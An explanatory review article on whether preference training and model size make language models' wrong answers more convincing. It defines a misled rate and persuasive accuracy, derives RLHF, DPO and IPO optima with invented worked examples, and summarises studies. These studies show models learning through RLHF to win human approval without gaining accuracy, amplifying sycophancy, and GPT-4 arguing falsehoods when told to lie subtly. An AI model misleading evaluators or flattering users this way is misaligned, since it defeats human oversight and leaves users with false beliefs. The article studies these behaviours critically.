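# Persuasive accuracy of language models: whether smaller or fine-tuned models mislead users more often

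## What it means for a model to mislead a user

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about health, law, science and their own work. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, note that a chatbot usually adds supporting details to a factual answer and worked steps to a mathematical one. Here, *analysis* means the answer plus the reasoning offered for it, and *reader* means whoever reads the analysis and decides what to believe. The reader is normally a person, though some experiments use a second language model instead.

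A model misleads a user when its answer is wrong and the user accepts it. This definition doesn't require intent, so it covers both an arithmetic slip with a fluent explanation and a falsehood that someone told the model to defend. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims. Those who used a model's explanations worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate, but they relied too heavily on the model when its explanation was wrong.

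Researchers usually compare models by counting how many test questions each one gets right, which doesn't measure whether readers would notice the errors. Two models can each get 40 of 100 questions wrong, but a reader might catch far more of one model's errors than the other's. Training can also make a model's errors more convincing without changing their number. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly such a case, in which training raised human approval of a model's outputs but barely raised their correctness.

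### Model size and post-training

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A "7B" model, the size that Wen and colleagues trained, has seven billion parameters. Developers of commercial models often don't disclose this number, so comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, for example, doesn't isolate the effect of size from the effects of other changes between the two.

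A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use, since it may well continue a question with more questions. Whatever training developers give it after that point is post-training. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, write the quantity that SFT minimises as

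$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example response, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) of that response. The loss is large when the model finds the example unlikely, so training makes such responses more likely. What the model picks up depends on the examples. Wen and colleagues used 531 question-answering examples, each with an argument for the answer. Dalmiere and colleagues used text from conspiracy websites and then a set of persuasive arguments.

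Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which responses are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate responses or pick the better of two, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict their judgements. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly run RLHF after SFT.

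Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It takes pairs of responses to one prompt and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, using a frozen copy of the earlier model as the point of reference. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a variant of DPO. For any response $y$ to the prompt $x$, let $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. This number is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was. The IPO loss is then

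$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ the losing one and $\tau$ a constant chosen before training. The difference $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the winner and away from the loser. The squared term is smallest when this shift equals $1/(2\tau)$, so any overshoot is penalised, which keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

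None of these methods favours truth by design. Someone who picks the better of two chatbot replies may be responding to correctness, tone or length, but the data record only the choice. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, the preferred argument in each pair had shifted people's ratings of a claim over two points further than the other. The label "preference-optimised" is therefore not very informative unless one knows what pairs were used.

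### Counting misled readers

Take a set of questions with known answers, a model that answers them, and readers who accept or reject each answer. Three proportions describe the outcome:

- *answer accuracy*, $a$: the share of questions that the model gets right;
- *acceptance when right*, $t$: the share of its right answers that readers accept;
- *false acceptance rate*, $f$: the share of its wrong answers that readers accept.

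Two further quantities follow from them:

$$\text{misled rate} = (1-a)f \qquad\qquad \text{persuasive accuracy} = \frac{at}{at + (1-a)f}$$

The misled rate is a share of all questions, and it is the number to look at if the worry is how many false beliefs a model leaves behind. Persuasive accuracy is a share of accepted answers only. It matters to a reader who has just been won over and wonders how far to trust the result. Rewriting it as odds shows where it comes from:

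$$\frac{\text{persuasive accuracy}}{1-\text{persuasive accuracy}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

The first factor describes the model and the second describes its readers. If readers accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, then $t/f = 1$ and persuasive accuracy equals answer accuracy.

"Persuasive accuracy" has no settled meaning in the literature, and the definition above is only a working one. The closest published measure is the "precision" that Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compute in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*: of the answers a user judges correct, the share that are correct. They call the share that are incorrect "false trust". Other papers use similar terms for different things. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), "accuracy under positive persuasion" is a model's own accuracy after an attempt to persuade it. In *The Levers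 of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), accuracy concerns the truth of the claims a model makes in conversation. The "correctness rate" in *Persuasion at Play* (2025) is how often people correctly sort true claims from false ones after reading persuasive text. The false acceptance rate does have a direct equivalent, which Wen and colleagues report as the "human false positive rate".

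### A worked example with three models

The figures below are invented. Each model answers 1,000 questions.

| | $a$ | $t$ | $f$ | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Persuasive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 420 | 120 | 78% |
| Large model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 810 | 60 | 93% |
| Small model after post-training | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 510 | 240 | 68% |

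Readers accept 70% of the small model's 600 right answers (420) and 30% of its 400 wrong ones (120). Of the 540 answers they accept, 78% are right.

The large model misleads readers on 60 questions, half as many as the small model, even though readers catch only 40% of its errors, compared with 70% of the small model's. Which model is "more misleading" depends on whether one counts the questions on which readers are misled or the share of errors they miss. Someone who asks many everyday questions ends up with fewer false beliefs using the large model, but someone who relies on catching mistakes is worse off with it. In the odds formula, the readers' factor $t/f$ falls from 2.3 for the small model to 1.5 for the large one, while the model's factor $a/(1-a)$ rises from 1.5 to 9, so the large model's higher persuasive accuracy comes entirely from making fewer errors.

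Post-training the small model doubles the number of misleading answers, from 120 to 240, and persuasive accuracy drops to 68%. An ordinary accuracy test would show no change, and scoring the readers' verdicts would show only a small one. Correct verdicts fall only from 700 (420 right answers accepted, 280 wrong answers rejected) to 670, because readers also accept 90 more right answers, which offsets most of the increase in misleading answers.

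In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation attached to the same answer. A plain explanation lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points for wrong answers and 10.7 for right ones. Accepting more wrong answers lowers accuracy and accepting more right answers raises it, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. The judges were models, so the effects may differ in size for people, but the same two changes would offset each other in anyone's overall accuracy.

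Cai and colleagues also use signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, to separate two reasons why $f$ might rise. Readers may become more willing to say yes, or they may get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The value $d' = z(t) - z(f)$ measures how well they tell the two apart, where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. In the invented example, $d'$ is 1.05 for the small model and 1.03 for the large one, so the large model's readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones about as well as the small model's readers but are more willing to accept answers. For the post-trained model, $d'$ is 0.78. Its readers are more willing to accept answers and also worse at telling right ones from wrong ones, which is a more worrying combination.

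Persuasive accuracy also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of wrong answers in the test. Palod and colleagues had each participant judge the model's answers to eight exam problems, four right and four wrong. Among participants who saw an explanation arguing for the answer, 56.2% of the answers they judged correct were in fact correct. If the rates at which participants accepted right and wrong answers stayed the same but the model was right 90% of the time, the figure would be about 92%. So persuasive accuracy from an artificially balanced test should not be read as a forecast for ordinary use.

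### What readers would have believed anyway

So far, "accepted" has been used to mean "persuaded", but a reader may accept a wrong answer either because the analysis was convincing or because they would have picked that answer without help. The reading test used in several experiments in this field shows how much this difference can matter.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about English stories and articles that average around 5,000 tokens. At least three annotators read the whole text and answered without a time limit. Five others had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a keyword. On about half of the questions, most of the hurried annotators chose a wrong answer, and these questions form the test's HARD subset. New readers with unlimited time reached 93.5% accuracy by majority vote. The test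 is useful here because the experimenter can be fairly sure which answer is right, while a reader short of time has to rely on whatever analysis the model supplies.

Wen and colleagues kept only two of the four options, the right answer and the wrong option that annotators had voted the best distractor. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage, the question, and the model's answer and argument. An evaluator guessing at random would accept half of all wrong answers, so a false acceptance rate of 50% is no evidence of persuasion. Every evaluator also saw an argument, so we can't know how many would have chosen the wrong option on their own.

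This problem mostly doesn't affect their comparison of false acceptance before and after RLHF. They computed both rates only on questions that the model got wrong both times. Each question had two options, so both versions must have picked the same wrong answer, which was equally plausible on its own in both cases. We can therefore attribute the difference between the two rates to the arguments, but not the level of either rate.

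To measure how much the analysis misleads users, an experiment needs a control group that answers the same questions without it. If $b$ is the share of this group that picks the model's wrong answer, the effect of the analysis is $f - b$. For example, if $b = 0.45$ for the post-trained small model above, where $f = 0.60$, users would have believed 180 of the 240 misleading answers without the analysis, and the analysis accounts for a net 60.

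Economists often also exclude people who would have done what the message urges without seeing it. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, does this with a "persuasion rate" developed by Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow. When everyone in the treated group sees the message and nobody in the control group does, the rate is $(f-b)/(1-b)$, here $0.15/0.55$, or 27%. With patchier exposure, the formula also divides by the difference in exposure between the groups. Both figures are net effects, so an analysis that leads ten readers into an error and ten others out of it would score zero.

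*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, treats persuasion as a measurable change in belief, attitude or intended behaviour. Researchers establish such a change in several ways. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) includes a control group that takes a quiz without a persuader. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded each participant's answers and confidence on 30 questions, then had them discuss five of the questions with an advisor. Recording answers first shows who switched, which a separate control group cannot do, but it is less good at ruling out switches that people would have made on a second look anyway. Dalmiere and colleagues combined the two approaches, measuring political attitudes before and after participants read a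 text, which for one group was neutral. GPT-4's arguments changed attitudes no more than the neutral text did.

In another, narrower control, readers see the model's answer without its reasoning, which isolates the effect of the explanation. Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people and found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Palod and colleagues also included an answer-only group. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 75.0% and precision from 53.3% to 56.2%. But the reported figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from about 53% to 58%. The explanation slightly improved persuasive accuracy but worsened the misled rate, so one measure is not enough. With 25 people in each group, neither change deserves much weight as an estimate.

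### Natural errors and assigned sides

Experiments also differ in where the wrong answers come from. In a *natural-error* design, the model tries to answer correctly and the researchers study its mistakes. In an *assigned-side* design, the researchers tell the model which answer to argue for, sometimes a false one. Wen and colleagues similarly distinguish "unintended" from "intended" sophistry, and they classify their own work as a study of the unintended kind because neither the prompts nor the training data steered the model toward deception.

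The misled rate is meaningful only for natural errors, because an experimenter who assigns sides also decides how often the model is wrong. But natural errors are hard to compare across models. A stronger model gets fewer questions wrong, and those questions are probably harder. Readers may find them harder too, so a higher $f$ could reflect the questions more than the quality of the arguments. Assigning sides avoids this problem by making every model defend the same wrong answer to the same question.

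An experiment's design also determines whether it measures a model's *ability* to mislead when given that task, or its *propensity* to mislead people in ordinary use without being told to. For example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a model arguing alone for an assigned answer convinced its judge 52% of the time after SFT and DPO, up from 36% after SFT only. This is a gain in ability, and it doesn't measure how often the same model would mislead someone who simply asked it a question.

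*Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can mislead more when it has been given a wrong answer than when it has been told to lie. The researchers gave GPT-4 a QuALITY passage and had it advise a second model that could see only part of the text or none of it. When GPT-4 had the right answer and was told to lie subtly, the second model's accuracy fell by 3.6 to 7 points compared with truthful advice. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a wrong answer as if it were correct and asked it to be helpful, accuracy fell by 15.2 to 23 points. Hou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have a low propensity to deceive, perhaps because of safety training, even though it can convince a reader of something false. A simpler explanation could be that a model that has the right answer tends to reveal some of it unintentionally.

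The more damaging condition is also closer to an everyday mistake, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer is false. It still differs from a natural error, because Hou and colleagues chose the wrong answer at random. A model's own mistakes probably cluster on options that the passage makes plausible, and a hurried reader may well find those plausible too.

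## Why training and size could change how convincing wrong answers are

Preference optimisation favours responses that people like, and people can like a wrong answer. To explain how this could make a model more misleading, Wen and colleagues separate three rewards, each of which gives a score to a model's output:

- *Correctness* ($R^*$) is what developers want. Establishing it usually takes several experts without a time limit, which costs too much for large-scale training.
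- *Human judgement* ($R^{\text{human}}$) is the verdict of one person with limited time, and it is what developers usually collect.
- *The training proxy* ($R^{\text{train}}$) is an automatic stand-in for human judgement, usually a reward model fitted to people's choices.

Training directly raises only the proxy score. Its effect on approval and correctness depends on why a response scores well. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model trained with ROUGE, a simple measure of word overlap, that ended up writing barely readable summaries with high scores. Such summaries do little harm because anyone who reads them will reject them. A proxy is more harmful when it has the same weaknesses as the reader. Hurried people tend to approve of assertive or long answers even when these contain mistakes, so a reward model fitted to their choices will probably score such answers highly too. Training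 can then raise approval without raising correctness.

In a pilot study for their programming experiment, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The researchers therefore set the proxy to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and to 0 otherwise. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, about 34 per problem. The proxy was a fairly good model of the human checkers, including what they missed. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between correctness and human verdicts.

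Training a model for approval may well improve its accuracy, because right answers are often easier to defend. The outcome depends on which responses the model already produces and on how strongly training optimizes for approval.

### How preference training reweights responses

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard RLHF objective for a prompt $x$ as

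$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second penalizes moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\left[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ over the new model's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical. Developers include the penalty partly because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those in its training data.

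The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the new probability of response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its old probability, usually from the model after SFT, and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly moving away from the starting model is penalised, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimisation. $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

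We can check that this is the optimum by solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other model does better.

For any two responses $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

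Correctness appears nowhere in this expression. It matters only as far as it affects the reward.

Now take an invented model with three kinds of response. It gives right answers with probability 0.60, and 70% of readers approve of them. It gives convincing wrong answers with probability 0.10 (80% approve) and unconvincing wrong ones with probability 0.30 (30% approve). Let the reward be exactly the share of readers who approve, so that the reward model makes no mistakes about people. The formula gives these results for different values of $\beta$:

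| | Right | Convincing wrong | Unconvincing wrong | Approval | Misled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% | 59% | 17% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 70% | 14% | 16% | 65% | 16% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 74% | 20% | 5% | 70% | 18% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 68% | 31% | 1% | 73% | 25% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 45% | 55% | 0% | 76% | 44% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, answer accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, but the misled rate also rises, from 17% to 25%. Training removes nearly all the errors that readers would have caught. Of the 29 percentage points removed, 8 become right answers and 21 become convincing wrong ones. The false acceptance rate rises from 43% to 79%, and persuasive accuracy falls from 71% to 66%.

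Light training ($\beta = 0.5$) raises accuracy and lowers the misled rate, but very strong training ($\beta = 0.05$) makes the model wrong more often than right. Approval rises in every row, so a developer who tracked only approval would have no reason to stop. A developer who also tracked accuracy would see a warning in the last row, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the model would still look better than it did before training.

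The result depends on the example's assumption that the response with the highest approval is wrong. If right answers had the highest approval, strong enough optimisation would eventually remove the wrong ones. The effect on a real model therefore depends on how often its most convincing response to a prompt is false, which surely varies by subject and by how much time readers have. Real training also only approximates the optimum.

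*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how sensitive the best model is to small changes in reward when two responses have nearly equal rewards. Without a penalty, the best model in the example always gives the response with the highest approval. If the share of readers who approved of right answers rose from 79% to 81%, it would switch from giving only convincing wrong answers to giving only right ones. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the same rise would increase the ratio of right to convincing wrong answers by a factor of only 1.2. Xu proves that rewarding varied responses, known as entropy regularisation, also makes the switch gradual.

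Xu suggests that such jumps explain what Wen and colleagues observed, which Xu describes as a shift from truthful responses to persuasive, misleading ones. But accuracy barely changed in Wen and colleagues' experiments. A jump from a weak argument to a strong one for the same wrong answer would fit better, since a response includes both the answer and the argument.

### What DPO and IPO change

DPO reaches the same optimum by treating the language model itself as the reward model. Recall that $s(y)$ is the log of a response's new probability minus the log of its old one. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

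$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choices between two options. It assumes that each response has a score and that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The subtraction removes $Z(x)$, which is fortunate, because computing it would mean summing over every possible response. What remains depends only on the language model and its frozen copy:

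$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\right]\right)\right]$$

Minimising this loss makes the choices in the data as likely as possible. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) confirm in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF and DPO have the same optima when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove the problem in the worked example.

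Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only under a further condition. If the starting model favours the losing response strongly enough, the optimum still favours it, and DPO's loss can fall while the model keeps ranking the pair wrongly. But they also say that RLHF's optimum ranks the pair the same way, so this looks more like a limit on both methods than a difference between them.

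It can also be a useful limit. In the invented example, people slightly prefer convincing wrong answers to right ones, but the starting model gives right answers six times as often. The trained model still gives right answers more often at $\beta = 0.1$, but at $\beta = 0.05$ people's preference outweighs that lead and convincing wrong answers become more common.

IPO deals with a different weakness, which appears when every labeller prefers the same response. The Bradley–Terry model can then fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Such agreement is likely in small samples. Even if 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will all pick it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this in practice because its reward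 model never fits such data perfectly.

IPO replaces the reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison model, $\mu$. Its optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{p(y \succ \mu \mid x)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is that winning probability and $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. A probability can't exceed one, so no response can gain on another by more than a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$. This keeps the penalty effective when choices are unanimous, and it is the reason for the fixed target of $1/(2\tau)$ in the IPO loss. But IPO only limits how far people's choices can move the model. If they choose convincing falsehoods, it still moves the model toward them.

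### When agreement earns reward

A wrong response may earn a high reward simply because it agrees with the user. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated view because the user holds it, even when the view is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when preference training makes sycophancy more common.

Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $q$ be the probability that the starting model endorses the belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over its endorsing responses, and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting ones. (Shapira and colleagues define $\beta$ as the inverse of the $\beta$ used here, so their formulas look slightly different.) At the optimum, the probability of endorsement changes by

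$$\frac{q\,(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Sycophancy on that prompt therefore rises exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. If the starting model almost always corrects the user, the factor $q(1-q)$ is close to zero and training has little to amplify. Under light training, the direction of the change depends only on which group has the higher average reward, but strong training can reverse it because the exponential gives great weight to rare responses with very high rewards.

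The same formula works for any yes-or-no property of a response. In the example above, it gives an increase of 21 percentage points for "wrong but convincing", from 10% to 31%.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the people who label the data. They take every pair of one endorsing and one correcting response, and average the log-odds that people prefer the endorsing one. This average equals the gap in mean reward if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the data are unlimited and the reward model can fit any pattern. It can be negative even if people favour agreement in most pairs. For example, people might choose agreement 60% of the time in nineteen pairs out of twenty, but only once in 10,000 times in the twentieth, perhaps because the endorsing response is dangerous. The average would then be slightly negative, and light training would reduce sycophancy. When the Bradley–Terry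 model doesn't hold exactly, the bias has to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit.

Labellers might favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. They didn't test this, but it would be worth testing. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on data from Chatbot Arena, a website whose users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

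The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They added misleading user beliefs to factual questions, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers drew several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Correcting responses therefore scored higher on average on most prompts, and the theorem doesn't imply that sycophancy must rise overall. The 30–40% is only a rough estimate of the quantity in the theorem, because the researchers instructed a model to endorse or correct the belief, and responses written without that instruction may score differently.

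The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

When training would otherwise raise sycophancy, this penalty holds it at the starting model's level, but does not reduce the sycophancy already there. Among models that meet this limit, the resulting model is the closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum, as measured by KL divergence. Applying the penalty requires knowing during training which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse that belief. An automatic detector would make mistakes, and training could well favour sycophantic responses that it misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

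By design, the analysis leaves out errors a model makes when the user has expressed no view. It also doesn't address persuasion in the sense of $f - b$, the effect of an analysis compared with no analysis. A user who already holds a false belief would probably have kept it without the model's agreement, though agreement may make them more confident.

### What imitation teaches

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers without a reward, and its loss counts every token equally, whether or not that token carries a fact. Suppose an answer has 60 tokens, of which 3 state the key fact and 57 supply the phrasing around it. If the model gives each phrasing token a probability of 0.5 and each factual token 0.05, the phrasing contributes about 39.5 to the loss and the fact about 9. Raising the probability of each phrasing token to 0.9 would cut the total loss from about 48.5 to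 15 without teaching the model the fact.

Phrasing also carries over to new questions more easily than facts do. An example about one drug may teach a model the tone for answers about every drug, but it gives the dosage of only one. The example's writer presumably knew that dosage and had good reason to sound sure, but the model may learn to sound equally sure about drugs whose dosages it can't reliably give. If it used to sound hesitant mainly when it was wrong, the new style also removes a cue that readers could have used to spot errors. The false acceptance rate would then rise while answer accuracy stayed the same.

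Fine-tuning examples can also make a model less likely to mislead users. A model trained on a large amount of text learns common misconceptions along with facts. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers may want a model to know about a misconception that half of people believe without asserting it half the time. Accurate examples can make the model more likely to state the better of the answers it has already learned. Examples that quote evidence or check a calculation may teach it habits that prevent errors or make them easier to spot.

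Hedging is harder to teach well because the training examples need to express doubt where the model is unreliable, and their writer may not know where that is. If the doubt falls in the wrong places, the model may learn to hedge as a style rather than as a sign that it could be wrong. Studies of readers are needed to show how strongly any of this affects them, because the loss function doesn't measure it.

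SFT also affects the result of later preference training, because it supplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose SFT had made more of the errors in the earlier example convincing, so that the model began with 60% right answers, 20% convincing wrong ones and 20% unconvincing wrong ones. Its initial accuracy would be the same, but after preference training at $\beta = 0.1$, accuracy would fall to 52% and the misled rate would reach 38%, compared with 68% and 25% in the original example.

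### Fewer errors, but harder ones to spot

A larger model usually gets more questions right, which lowers the misled rate. It may also write more fluent and coherent arguments, including for its wrong answers, which would raise the false acceptance rate. But this rate can rise even if the arguments don't improve.

The previous section's worked example shows how a model's size could make its wrong answers more or less convincing. Readers accepted 30% of the small model's 400 wrong answers and 60% of the large model's 100. Suppose readers accept 20% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones.

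| | Small model's errors | Accepted | Large model's errors | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 300 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtle | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 100 | 60 |

The larger model no longer makes obvious errors but still makes every subtle one. Although no single error has become more convincing, the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that users accept) doubles because only the subtle errors remain.

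If the larger model's arguments were also better, readers might accept 90 of its 100 errors, still fewer than the 120 they accept from the small model. The misled rate can never exceed the error rate, so a larger model whose error rate is below the smaller model's misled rate can't mislead people more often on the same questions. When the gap in accuracy is narrower, the larger model misleads people more often if the false acceptance rate rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. People may also bring harder questions to a model they think is better, or check its answers less carefully, and either would reduce its advantage.

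Post-training can again change which model misleads users more often. A larger model might start with 80% right answers, 15% convincing wrong ones and 5% unconvincing wrong ones, with the same approval rates as in the reweighting example. Before preference training, its misled rate is 13.5%, lower than the smaller model's 17%. After training at $\beta = 0.1$, its rate is 27%, slightly higher than the smaller model's 25%, because more of its initial answers were convincing but wrong, and training amplified them. Whether real models behave like this depends on how many of their errors are convincing and how many are not.

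## Human checkers before and after a model is post-trained

Showing people a model's answers from before and after a stage of training is the most direct way to find out how that stage affects its errors. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the best-known early evidence comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which studied models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Human raters scored these models well because their answers were as fluent, confident and well structured as ChatGPT's, but their facts were much weaker. More imitation data brought their style still closer to ChatGPT's, but training on a broad range of its answers didn't improve accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered it. Raters without specialist knowledge or much time often chose answers that only sounded right.

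This fits the idea that style transfers more easily than facts. It is weaker evidence about whether users are misled, because someone who picks the better-sounding of two answers doesn't necessarily believe it, and counting such choices doesn't give a false acceptance rate. In later experiments, people judged whether each answer was right, which does give one. But those experiments started from an already fine-tuned model, so they measure what happens after SFT, not the effect of SFT itself.

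### More approval without more accuracy

Wen and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind, using a reading task and a programming task. For reading, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on arguments about QuALITY questions and then trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They did this with two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and a general one trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference solutions from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems, and then rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

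The researchers hired 45 people to check the reading answers and 20 to check the programs. After a training phase, they dropped the careless ones, including those who simply accepted the model's arguments. The 35 remaining reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten remaining programming evaluators were students with Python experience. Reading evaluators had three minutes per question and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programming evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. All evaluators rated their confidence that the output was right from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

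Each evaluation used 250 questions. The versions of the model from before and after PPO were both right on 100 questions and both wrong on another 100, and only one version was right on the remaining 50. The researchers then reweighted the results to match how often each case occurs.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
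| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the outputs, which is worse than random guessing.

The paper doesn't report the misled rate, but its change follows from the other figures. Approval is $A = at + (1-a)f$, and the evaluators' error rate is $E = a(1-t) + (1-a)f$, because an evaluator errs by rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. Adding the two gives

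$$(1-a)f = \frac{A + E - a}{2}$$

If accuracy $a$ stays the same, the misled rate therefore rises by half the sum of the rises in approval and error. That is about 11 points for reading with the task-specific reward, 8 for reading with the general reward and 14 for programming. Each point of accuracy gained would lower these estimates by half a point. Subtracting the estimates from the rise in approval gives the change in right answers accepted, about −5, +1 and 0 points, so virtually all of the additional approval went to wrong answers. This is worse than in the earlier invented example of post-training, where readers also accepted more right answers.

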